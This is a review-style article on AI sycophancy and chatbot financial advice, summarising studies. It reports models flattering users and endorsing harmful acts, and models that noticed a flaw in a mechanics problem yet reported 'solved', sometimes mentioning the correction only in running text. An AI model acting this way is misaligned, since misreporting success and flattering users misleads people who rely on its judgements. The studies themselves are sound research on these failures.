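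On 3,027 general advice questions, people endorsed 39% of users, and the models' average was 48% higher. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes the paper's overall figure of 49% as an average over these questions and a set of Reddit posts. The human rate on the posts was zero, which rules out a relative increase, so the 49% is probably in percentage points. If the 48% is too, the models endorsed nearly 90% of users on the advice questions, rather than the little under 60% that a relative increase would give.

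The Reddit posts came from a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models judged the poster not at fault in 51% of them. This is a miss rate without a false-alarm rate, because the set contained no innocent posters. Random guessing would have cleared 50%, so the result can't distinguish leniency from guessing. The comparison on general advice is better evidence of leniency, although it leaves out the many replies that took no clear side. A third set described harmful or dishonest acts, such as submitting work with a former supervisor's signature pasted onto it. When the models took a side on these, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

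Sycophantic replies do not always sound like flattery. One user had pretended to be unemployed for two years to deceive a girlfriend. According to Stanford University, a model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how such replies affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, and read an AI reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who received agreeable replies rated themselves more in the right, by 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments, and were less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28%, 21% and 10%. Whether the AI's tone was warm or machine-like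 made no significant difference to either result. Participants also preferred the agreeable replies, which gives developers little reason to remove them.

The comparison in the live chats exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery because it combines the effects of an agreeable adviser and a hostile one. In the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and "morally unacceptable". The comparison shows that a verdict can change how people see their own conduct after one conversation, but it doesn't show how they would have felt without any advice.

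Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more favourable result in an experiment with 1,500 participants, covering 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The AI was measurably sycophantic, because it offered more considerations in favour of what the user was already inclined to do. Its advice still moved people away from their initial leanings on average, though more sycophantic advice did this less. So a critique that favours what the baker is already inclined to do may still change her mind, provided that it includes the problem at all.

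### Noticing a flaw and reporting success

A model can also mention a flaw and still return a favourable verdict. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. The two versions in each pair were almost identical, except that one had a changed figure or assumption that made the situation physically impossible. The models had to finish with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and were not told in the request that a problem might be flawed.

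In one pair, the loads on a beam lift its left end by about 3.5 mm. The flawed version includes a gauge reading that puts the same end 2.84 mm *lower* than before. GPT-6 Astra identified the contradiction and reported that it could not solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 also identified it, but then ignored the reading, solved the rest and reported "solved". The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the reading and used it in its answer.

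Three recent models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 answered a corrected version of the problem. Five of those 11 disclosed the correction only in the running text, so anyone who read only the final summary would have missed it. Eight of the 12 failures involved the same kind of beam and gauge, so the pattern may be less common on other problems. AI raters classified the replies, with numerical checks of the answers.

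The tenant could have a similar problem. Suppose his lease gives the rent as $1,200 a month in one clause and $1,250 in a schedule at the back, and he asks what he will pay over two years. A model might answer $28,800 and mention the second figure only in passing. If he has asked for just the total, the model may not mention the second figure at all.

Yang and Wang also tried a warning on nine of the pairs, telling the models to check for missing, contradictory or impossible information and letting them report a problem as "flawed". Every model that had missed a flaw caught more with the warning. Opus 5 went from catching three of the nine flaws to all nine, and Sonnet 5 from none to eight. But five of the 14 models also rejected more sound problems, up to three of the nine. GPT-5.5 handled both versions correctly in seven pairs without the warning, but in only four with it.

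Changing only the answer form had a similar effect. In a retest with four Claude models, the researchers replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 4.8 then rejected all 30 flawed problems, up from nine, but the number of sound problems it solved fell from 24 to 19. Opus 5 improved with almost no downside, going from 12 rejections to 30 while still solving the sound problems. Asking a model to "check this lease for contradictions" is therefore likely to turn up more of them, but the number of false alarms depends on the model.

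The retest also shows how unstable these results can be. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in a run with the same prompts soon afterwards. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or its results vary that much anyway.

### Where sycophancy comes from

The usual explanation for AI flattery is that people who compare answers during training tend to prefer those that agree with them, so training rewards agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts the main evidence. Sharma and colleagues analysed human comparisons from Anthropic in 2024 and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

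*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out the mathematics of this explanation (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the standard form of this training, the odds that the model gives one answer and not another change as follows:

new odds = old odds × *e*^(Δ/β)

Here Δ is the difference between the predicted ratings of the two answers, and β is larger the more firmly the developers hold the model to its earlier behaviour. As an invented example, suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time before training, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55 of 100 comparisons. The usual method of converting comparisons into ratings gives a Δ of about 0.2. If β is 0.1, training raises the odds of agreeing more than sevenfold, so the model agrees 76% of the time. Training can thus turn a slight bias among raters into a strong tendency in the model.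 The paper proves that sycophancy increases when agreeing answers are over-represented among the highly rated answers the model could already give before this stage.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute that human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published copies from each stage of training. Three tests measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user pushed back, how often it echoed the user's opinions, and how much it flattered people who asked for advice. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from general text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage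 points.

OLMo 3's score for flattery in personal advice rose from 53% after pre-training to 84% after training on example answers. Preference training added only four points. On the pushback test, all three models scored worst right after pre-training. But OLMo 3 echoed the user's opinion in 82% of cases after preference training and in 94% after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

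This is good evidence that preference data are not the main cause in these three models, but weaker evidence about the large commercial chatbots, whose developers may use quite different data and far more training on ratings. The two accounts are partly compatible, because training on ratings can only amplify a tendency that the model already has. Human taste may also enter earlier, since somebody has to write or select the example answers. If Yang, Zehr and colleagues are right, developers will have to change the texts and example answers that models learn from, as well as correct the raters' bias.

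Both accounts are about agreement, and neither directly explains over-critique. A model trained to give people what they seem to want may also criticize when they seem to want criticism. The results on memory fit this idea but do not test it.

### The missing test with leases and funds

Few of these experiments used a contract or an investment. The tasks with known answers were sums, short arguments, proofs and mechanics problems. Cahyono and Subramanian asked about investments, but their questions were a sentence or two long and had no correct answer. A lease is much longer than these tasks, which of its clauses is worst may depend on local law, and the tenant wants to know both whether a clause is dangerous and whether to sign.

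The wording of a request might distort a model's overall judgement of a lease more than its search for an exit penalty. Finding a penalty is similar to finding an arithmetic error, where the kindness notes did limited damage. Judging the whole lease is closer to choosing between poems, where they did much more. Researchers could test this guess by taking leases with and without a harmful clause, telling the model in some runs that the tenant loves the flat and in others that he wants a reason to walk away, and measuring the hit rate and the false-alarm rate each time.

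The tenant can do a small version of this himself by turning off the chatbot's memory and asking about the lease in several new conversations. In some he can sound keen to sign, and in others keen to leave. If the objection to clause 14 appears every time, it probably does not depend on what he seems to want.

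## Experiments that vary the client's facts

A tester can also keep the request the same and change the person who makes it. Suppose two couples ask about putting $60,000 into a stock fund, and both say they are comfortable with risk. One couple are 30 and have secure jobs, while the other are 63 and will live on the money from next year. The two answers should differ, even though nobody can say exactly how much either couple should hold in stocks. If a model gives both couples the same advice, the advice isn't based on their ages or plans.

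Investment advice already has a legal standard for which facts should affect it. Under this standard, called *suitability*, advice must fit the client's whole circumstances, including their willingness to take risks and their capacity to bear a loss, which depends on things like income, savings and when they will need the money. The standard is a useful test of a chatbot's advice, whether or not the chatbot has a legal duty to meet it.

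Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, looked for what they call *heuristic collapse*, in which advice appears to weigh many facts about a person but really depends on one or two of them. Detecting it requires comparing the advice given to many clients, because a portfolio of 80% stocks may be sensible for one client, and the explanation may mention her age and income even if neither affected the result.

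### A thousand invented clients

Ross and Lo, at MIT, invented 1,000 clients. Each had an age between 25 and 75, an income, savings, debts, dependents, an investment timeline and a stated risk tolerance at one of four levels from conservative to aggressive. Among real people, age and savings tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them affected the advice, so Ross and Lo made the traits almost uncorrelated. As a result, some of the clients may be improbable, such as a 75-year-old who plans to invest for more than 30 years.

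Four OpenAI models, GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4, then divided each client's money among 20 products, including savings accounts, government bonds, stock funds, cryptocurrency and a college savings plan. The models also had to explain how the client's profile led to the allocation.

Ross and Lo grouped the products into seven classes, such as stocks, bonds and cash. For each class, they fitted a simple statistical model that predicts the language model's allocation from the client's facts. They used either a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, or a linear regression, whichever predicted better for clients left out of the fitting. A statistical model that predicts the allocations badly can't show what they depend on. The one for GPT-4o's stock allocations explained 88% of their variation.

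The fitted model also gives each fact an importance. Dividing each importance by the total gives shares *s*₁ to *s*ₖ that add up to 1, and the concentration index is the sum of their squares:

FC = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

Economists use the same formula to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. In this invented example, advice depends on five facts:

| | Risk tolerance | Age | Income | Timeline | Debts | Index |
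| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All facts count equally | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.20 |
| One fact leads | 55% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.36 |
| One fact dominates | 88% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0.78 |

In the last row, risk tolerance alone contributes 0.88², or 0.77, which is nearly the whole index. GPT-4o's stock allocations almost exactly matched this row, with 88% of the predictive weight on risk tolerance and an index of 0.78.

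### What the portfolios depended on

This table gives the share of predictive weight that stated risk tolerance carried in each model, without web search:

| Model | Stocks | Bonds | Cash and savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% | under 30% |

In all four models, the client's stated risk tolerance had the largest influence on stock and bond allocations. Aggressive clients mostly got stocks, conservative clients mostly got bonds, and income made little difference. Ross and Lo put the weight of risk tolerance at 57% to 88% across most models. That range fits the stock and bond figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano but is too high for the other two. GPT-5.4 gave more weight to other facts about the client, and its cash allocations depended most on the client's liquid assets.

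High concentration is sometimes reasonable. GPT-4o put 84% of its weight for tax-advantaged accounts on whether the client had an education goal, and one of these accounts was the college savings plan. The index doesn't measure which facts *should* matter, so criticism of the models also has to rely on the suitability standard. By that standard, the models fell short because they gave weight to the client's willingness to take risk but very little to the client's capacity for it.

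Web search helped unevenly. The models almost never searched unless the instructions required it. When GPT-4o had to search, the weight on risk tolerance fell from 82% to 42% in its cash allocations but stayed at about 75% in its bond allocations. For stocks, Ross and Lo report that the index rose by 16% while the weight on risk tolerance fell to 81%. These results conflict, because with that weight the index could be at most 0.69, which is lower than before.

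Searching also made the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from client to client. For the full GPT-5.4, the average overlap between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet when AI judges from two other companies compared its explanations for 100 clients, they rated those written after a search as at least as relevant to the client as those written without one in 97% of cases. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper that put the same portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries and their languages, found a similar pattern. The explanations mentioned local context, but the advice was nearly uniform and did not account for the household's assets and debts even when the request stated them.

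Ross and Lo tested only OpenAI's models. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (Bond University, Australia, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,000 profiles, five times each. The models chose among portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in stocks. In all three models, risk tolerance and time horizon had by far the largest effects, while income, age and the client's goal had smaller but clear effects. This is somewhat better than Ross and Lo's result, because time horizon is part of a client's capacity to bear losses. Newer models may use more of the facts, or choosing among three portfolios may just be easier than dividing money among 20 products.

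### One person, two answers

Relying on stated risk tolerance is more of a problem because many people state it inconsistently. For its Survey of Consumer Finances, the US Federal Reserve asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers from none to substantial. Among 3,712 households in which the same person replied both times, 41% chose a different answer the second time, and the correlation between the two answers was only 0.47 (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026, *Same Person, Different Advice*).

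The researchers then sampled 800 of these households and asked seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. They described every household to each model twice, using the 2007 age, education, income and wealth both times. They changed only the risk answer, from the one given in 2007 to the one given in 2009.

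The recommended share of stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model, including households that gave the same answer twice. Among households whose answer changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Random variation in the models can't explain these shifts, because repeating an identical request moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys, so some people may really have become more cautious. But the average answer barely changed, and Bakshi and colleagues found swings of 11 to 18 points with a second group, who rated their willingness to take risks twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

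In another test, the researchers gave each of 100 households every rating from 0 to 10. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the households, whatever their age or wealth.

### How far the advice should move

Some movement is right, because a client who has become more willing to take risks should get different advice. To estimate how much is right, Bakshi and colleagues used a standard method from the theory of test scores. It treats each answer as a true attitude plus noise. Let *ρ* be the reliability of the answer, which they estimate by the correlation between a person's two answers, and let *R*² be the share of the variation in answers that the client's other facts predict. An adviser should then count only a fraction

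*λ* = (*ρ* − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²)

of the gap between the client's answer and the answer her other facts would predict.

With *ρ* = 0.47, noise makes up 53% of the variation in answers. The other facts predict 21%, and the remaining 26% comes from real differences in attitude that those facts don't predict. So when an answer differs from the prediction, 26/79 of the difference is real, and *λ* is 0.33. If a client's age and finances predict a 2 on the four-point scale and she answers 3, the best estimate of her attitude is 2.33.

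The benchmark also depends on how strongly each model would respond to a noise-free answer. The researchers estimated this by telling the models that answers to the question were very reliable. Five of the seven models responded almost as strongly without this note, which suggests that they normally treat the answer as reliable. Without the note, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly and Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded 77% as strongly, while the benchmark allows only 33%. By this measure, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have.

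Bakshi and colleagues point out that these figures assume a model's response under the note is its full response to the client's attitude. The figures are too high if a model ignored the note and kept discounting the answer, and too low if it took the note as a request to rely on the answer even more than usual. The estimate also depends on how much of the change in people's answers was real. If the reliability were 0.8, which is higher than any known for such a question, six models would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times too far, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be about right. The swings do not depend on any of these assumptions.

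### When the dominant fact is a noisy one

Together, the two findings mean that the advice can be unstable, because models rely heavily on the client's answer about risk and people don't always give the same answer. A careless answer would do little harm if a model gave it a tenth of the weight.

A rough estimate of the combined effect treats the shares of predictive weight as shares of the variation in advice, and assumes that 53% of the variation in risk answers is noise. The risk answer has 88% of the weight in GPT-4o's stock allocations, so about 47% (0.88 × 0.53) of the predictable differences between clients would be noise. For GPT-5.4, the risk answer has 55% of the weight, so the figure would be about 29%. The true figures are probably lower, because the estimate combines two studies with different clients and counts every change of answer as noise.

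Based on the audit's averages, a different answer to one question would move between $14,400 and $21,000 of the couple's $60,000 into or out of stocks. Across the seven models, the average swing was 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 or over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also limited how much older clients could hold in stocks.

Warning the models that the client's answer about risk was unreliable reduced the swings in most models' recommendations. But it also raised the average stock allocation recommended to clients who had said they would take no financial risk from 4% to 22%. This may correct for a careless answer, but it overrides clients who meant what they said.

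Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test, a new answer one level away from the old one moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. When the model had asked about the difference and the client replied that the new answer was a mistake, the advice moved by only 1.9 points. When the client confirmed the change, the advice moved at least as far as before. This is a best case because the researchers wrote the question and the replies, and real clients may be less clear about what they want. Still, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) similarly found that personalised advice improved investors' decisions only when the model had accurate information about their preferences.

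### Race, gender and the choice of chatbot

Other facts should not change the advice. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a study in which researchers gave seven chatbots three scenarios, about emergency savings, a first investment portfolio and withdrawals in retirement. They changed only the person's race and gender within each scenario.

ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for men and white people in the same position. Meta AI recommended fewer stocks to women. But all seven chatbots gave everyone the traditional advice on retirement, which is to withdraw 4% a year.

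Swarn Chatterjee, one of the researchers, suggests a model's advice may rest on the assumption that a minority man would need longer to find a new job. If so, the advice reflects a belief about a group, like an objection that applies to every bakery plan. But the university's account doesn't mention repeated runs, and without them some of the differences could be random.

The Bond University study did repeat its requests, and it found smaller effects. Ethnicity had no detectable influence on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more cautious with clients who were not white. For one client, chosen because small effects would show up clearly, Gemini had an estimated 37% chance of recommending the riskiest portfolio if the client was white and 27% to 29% if the client was Black, Hispanic or Asian. Only Claude responded detectably to gender, and it gave women slightly riskier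 portfolios, the opposite of what Meta AI did in the Georgia study. *AI Financial Advice*, a simulation of the lifetime effects of following GPT-5.2's advice, attributes a third of the gap between men's and women's recommended stock holdings to gender labels alone.

The choice of chatbot mattered more than any of this. For the same white client, the chance of being recommended the riskiest portfolio was 4% with GPT-5.5 and 17% with Claude. All three models agreed on only 73% of the profiles. When the client was saving for education, GPT-5.5 and Gemini recommended safer portfolios than for retirement, while Claude recommended riskier ones. Yet each model gave the same answer all five times for 83% to 92% of the profiles. A client who asks one chatbot repeatedly will therefore probably get a consistent answer, and may take that consistency as a sign that the answer is right.

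### Whether human advisers do any better

Human advisers also ask about risk tolerance, and robo-advisers (automated investment services) assign portfolios largely from short questionnaires. Those questionnaires are noisy too. In an experiment in *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, people tended to choose answers near the top of the list, so reversing the order changed the results. Bakshi and colleagues accept that any adviser who ties the portfolio closely to one noisy answer would produce the same swings. They also cite earlier research in which human advisers often gave similar portfolios to clients with different profiles.

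In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles. They concluded that the models can generally give suitable advice and that their reliance on risk preferences is largely appropriate. But the profiles differed only in risk preferences, home country, sustainability preferences, gender and investment experience, none of which shows whether the client can afford a loss. The study can therefore show that models follow clients' stated preferences, but not that they would advise clients against risks they want to take but can't afford.

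The available evidence suggests that human advisers rely less than language models on the risk tolerance a client declares. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) gave professional and lay advisers randomly assigned descriptions of investors. Both groups responded to the investors' characteristics broadly as portfolio theory recommends, though their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced them. A later study by the same group found a language model's advice about three times as sensitive to declared risk tolerance as people's advice, according to Bakshi and colleagues.

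King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose portfolios for the same ten fictional clients. Most of the AI set-ups responded to differences between clients less than the advisers did, although one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall distribution of the advisers' choices. An earlier draft by Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), *Financial advice behavior*, reports that the advisers' choices correlated about as strongly with the client's age (−0.41) as with how much risk they thought the client would take (0.40).

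So risk tolerance did not dominate these advisers' choices as it did GPT-4o's. However, ten clients are too few to separate the effect of age from that of wealth or income. The advisers also had to judge risk tolerance from a description, while Ross and Lo's models received it as a stated fact. One fault in the advisers' recommendations was that those with riskier personal portfolios were more likely to recommend the riskiest ones to clients.

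A fair comparison would give human advisers, robo-advisers and language models the same large set of clients, with traits that vary independently. Each client would appear twice, once with each of the two risk answers that one real person gave. No adviser could assess 1,000 clients, but several hundred advisers could each assess a few chosen at random. The researchers could then calculate the concentration index and the average swing for all three groups. They should also let the advisers and the models ask questions, since a good adviser would ask about a surprising answer. Even if the models did at least as well on these two measures as human advisers, the usual alternative, both could still give unsuitable advice.

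## Accuracy tests and lifetime simulations of financial advice

Advice can reflect every relevant fact about a client and still be wrong, for instance because it relies on a tax rate that no longer applies. Testers measure how often this happens by asking chatbots money questions and marking the replies. In the most widely reported recent test, the chatbots failed more often than they passed. Yet when economists simulated people who followed a chatbot's advice all their lives, the advice moved most of them closer to what economic theory recommends.

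### Where the 57% comes from

In September 2026, the financial press reported that AI models get financial questions wrong 57% of the time. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reported it on 14 September, and within a week 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026) had repeated it in Chinese, citing the *Financial Times*. The figure first appeared in Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn is a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms, so it gains if people conclude that a chatbot can't replace an adviser.

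Saturn's team asked 18 models 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, tax, mortgages and student loans, and ran each question five times. Randall (2026) explains in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the headline figure excludes one retired model, leaving just over 10,000 answers from 17 models.

An answer passed Saturn's test only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so a model could get most items right and still fail often. If a complete answer needs ten items and a model gets each one right 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰). The average pass rate in Saturn's test was also 43%.

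Most of the failures were omissions. According to Randall, 18.4% of failed answers left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Together these make up about 32% of all answers. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of the failures and out-of-date guidance for 2.3%, or about 3.5% and 1.3% of all answers. "Wrong or incomplete 57% of the time" would therefore be a fairer headline, although an answer that omits a deadline can cost the user as much as one that gives the wrong date.

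The rarer errors could be expensive too. In one answer that 金融界 describes, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained a pension rule incorrectly, which could have cost the user £17,500 in tax. In another, a model invented a rule that people who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans.

| Models and questions | Answers that failed |
| --- | --- |
| All 17 models | 57% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
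| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst free model | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna, the best free model | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, the best model overall | 39% |
| All models, easiest questions | 46% |
| All models, hard questions | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, hard questions | 67% |

The hard questions were scenarios in which several tax rules interacted and the answer needed precise figures. The easiest covered general financial knowledge and required no calculation. Oddly, the models failed nearly half of these easy questions, probably in large part because the marking was strict.

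The 57% also depends on the choice of models. The separate rates for free and paid models imply that about ten of the 17 were free, and a test with a larger share of paid models would have produced a lower figure. The 39% is more relevant than this average to someone who pays for one of the best models.

### Why published error rates differ

Which?, a British consumer organisation, ran a smaller test in 2026. It put 15 common money questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, and to the AI Overviews in Google search results. Its experts marked each answer out of 20 on each of five criteria, including accuracy. Gemini scored 67% for accuracy, Copilot 66%, AI Overviews 61%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity 58% each.

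These percentages are shares of the available marks, so they aren't directly comparable to Saturn's 43%, which is a share of correct answers. A chatbot could score 58% if all 15 of its answers were partly right, but those answers might all fail under Saturn's rule.

A test from March 2025 shows how much scores can depend on the marking criteria. Mind Matters' *LLMs Still Cannot be Trusted for Financial Advice* describes putting 12 questions to four models. A correct analysis earned one point, or half a point if the arithmetic was wrong. ChatGPT-4o scored 5 out of 12, DeepSeek-V2 scored 4, Grok 3 Beta scored 3 and Gemini 2 scored 1.5.

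In one question, a shop offered a $999.99 television for 12 monthly payments of $175.50. All four models correctly calculated the total payments as $2,106. DeepSeek then divided the extra $1,106 by the price and gave the annual interest rate as 110.6%. That is too low, because the buyer pays off part of the debt every month and owes the full price only at the start. The true rate is 166% if the first payment is due after a month, and 213% if it is due immediately. ChatGPT said the rate was probably over 100%. This is true and would be enough to put most people off, but the testers counted the answer as flawed because ChatGPT had not calculated the rate.

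The choice of questions matters as much. Which? picked its 15 questions from the subjects people search for most. The chatbots did best where the web offers a standard answer, such as how equity release works. The Mind Matters questions mostly required the model to compare sums of money at different dates. The only one all four models answered correctly was about avoiding gift tax by paying a college directly, a tip that many websites repeat.

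Results also go out of date quickly. Gies College of Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026) reports that researchers in Illinois gave the problems of 21 invented clients to ChatGPT-3.5 and later to version 4.0. The financial planner Sterling Raskie judged the advice both times. Version 4.0 made fewer mathematical errors and organised its answers a little better, but it still did not account for tax on lottery winnings. A brief check of version 5.0 found even fewer mathematical errors, though Raskie still thought the advice inadequate.

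One of the clients had secretly added 0.25% to his invoices for 25 years and made $5 million. Version 3.5 told him plainly that this was illegal, whereas version 4.0 said only that it "could be considered embezzlement". However, the researchers had also changed the prompt to tell version 4.0 that its clients praised it for being empathetic and friendly, and they suspected that this had softened the answer. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the newer model from that of the new prompt.

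Web search can also change the result. In the Which? test, Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist. OpenAI replied that in its own tests, with search enabled, ChatGPT had given different results. But search doesn't guarantee accuracy, since AI Overviews is part of a search engine and still gave the old rates. Saturn doesn't state in its public summary whether its models could search, which is an important gap in a test about current rules.

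AI advice can also be wrong for the user's country. When Which? asked about travel insurance without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini gave 60 to 180 days as the period insurers check for existing medical conditions. British insurers usually ask about at least the past two to five years.

The people who ran these tests had little reason to mark the answers generously. Which? sells guidance about money, Raskie is a planner judging a possible competitor, and a long-time critic of claims about AI co-wrote the Mind Matters article. This doesn't make their results wrong, and the AI companies have the opposite interest. Google objected, correctly, that 15 questions are not a representative sample. Josh Wilson, who ran the Which? test, told Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that if Which? could get such answers, anybody could. This is a good reason to take the errors seriously, but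 75 answers are too few to show how common they are.

Rankings of chatbots are even less dependable than error rates. Perplexity came first in a September 2025 Which? test, which also covered law, health and travel, but joint last with ChatGPT in the 2026 test. Yet Raconteur's *Investors warned over inaccurate AI guidance* reports a test in which ChatGPT came first, with 82 points out of 100.

### Simulating a lifetime of advice

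An answer to a tax question can be checked today, but the results of a savings plan take decades to appear. In *AI Financial Advice*, four economists at MIT and Stanford simulated people who ask GPT-5.2 for financial advice every year and always follow it.

They first asked 1,000 American adults to write three prompts each, and kept 952 of the responses after checks for vagueness and AI-written text. The first prompt described the person's finances, the second asked how much to spend over the coming year, and the third asked how to invest. The descriptions gave the model little information. They averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount.

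The economists then created 1,000 simulated people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Every year of every life goes through the same steps:

1. The computer picks a prompt at random from respondents of similar age, income and employment status. It replaces the figures in the prompt with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 answers in at most 200 words, with no memory of earlier years.
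3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the answer into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of asset: bonds and cash, diversified stock funds, individual stocks, and other risky assets such as gold and cryptocurrency.
4. The simulation draws that year's pay changes, job losses and investment returns, using probabilities based mostly on US data.

In one example, a 26-year-old with $62,223 a year after tax and $24,380 in savings asks how to go out more without sacrificing those savings. GPT-5.2 suggests an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses, automatic investments of 15–25% of gross pay, and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converts this advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 for bonds and cash, and $12,445 for stock funds. The stock investment is about 18% of gross pay, but investing several thousand dollars more would also fit the advice. The simulated results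 therefore depend partly on how GPT-5 Mini interprets GPT-5.2's advice.

### Savings, round numbers and lost jobs

The economists compared the results with life-cycle theory, which describes how people should spread their spending over their lives. Its usual recommendations are a reserve for bad years, broad ownership of stocks, and less money in stocks later in life, when people have fewer years of pay left to make up for losses. On these general points, the advice was better than what the respondents were already doing.

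| | Respondents' own behaviour | After following one round of advice | After following it every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own some stocks | About two-thirds | 5 to 10 points more | Nearly everyone |
| Average share in stocks | About 30% | About 5 points more | About 65%, falling after age 45 |
| Hold under $10,000 | Over 20% in every age group | Fewer in every age group | Almost nobody after age 30 |

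GPT-5.2 mostly recommended diversified funds. Many of the simulated people also ended up with some individual stocks or other risky assets, but each of these made up only 2–3% of its owners' wealth.

The advice also responded sensibly to what people wrote. Prompts that mentioned inflation, recessions or similar topics raised the recommended saving rate by about 4 percentage points and lowered the recommended share in stocks by 2. Mentions of financial hardship lowered the recommended saving rate by about 10 points. But some of the advice was fairly standard. Only 6% of respondents mentioned ready cash, while 84% of the answers did, usually to recommend an emergency fund.

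A single round of advice has only a small effect, so most of the benefit comes from following the advice for decades. Real people may ignore it, or follow it for a year and stop. The simulated people also can't borrow, so the results are little help to someone deciding whether to pay off a credit card first, even though "debt" was among the most common words in the real prompts.

The advice did worse on finer points. One was the balance between spending now and spending later. The theory assumes that people try to maximise

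*u*(*c*₀) + *βu*(*c*₁) + *β*²*u*(*c*₂) + …

where *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from a year's spending and *β* is the weight on next year's satisfaction relative to this year's. People normally care somewhat less about the future, so *β* is normally a little below 1. The value that best fits GPT-5.2's advice is 1.034. Someone with that *β* would value satisfaction in 30 years 2.7 times as much as satisfaction today. In plain terms, the advice tells people to save more than the theory can easily justify. The economists suggest that high targets may make sense if people usually fall short of them, but their simulated people never do.

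GPT-5.2 also relied on round numbers and rules of thumb. Multiples of 10% made up 31% of its recommended saving rates. In retirement, more than 98% of withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings a year, in line with a popular rule among financial advisers. Under the theory, hardly anyone would withdraw so little. A retired couple who followed the advice would be unlikely to run out of money but would live more frugally than they needed to.

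GPT-5.2's worst failure was arguably its advice on losing a job. When the simulated people became unemployed, their income fell by roughly half, and following the advice cut their spending by about the same percentage. Under the theory, spending barely falls, because people draw on their savings until they find work. GPT-5.2 had told these people for years to build up an emergency fund, but it did not tell them to use it properly when they lost their jobs.

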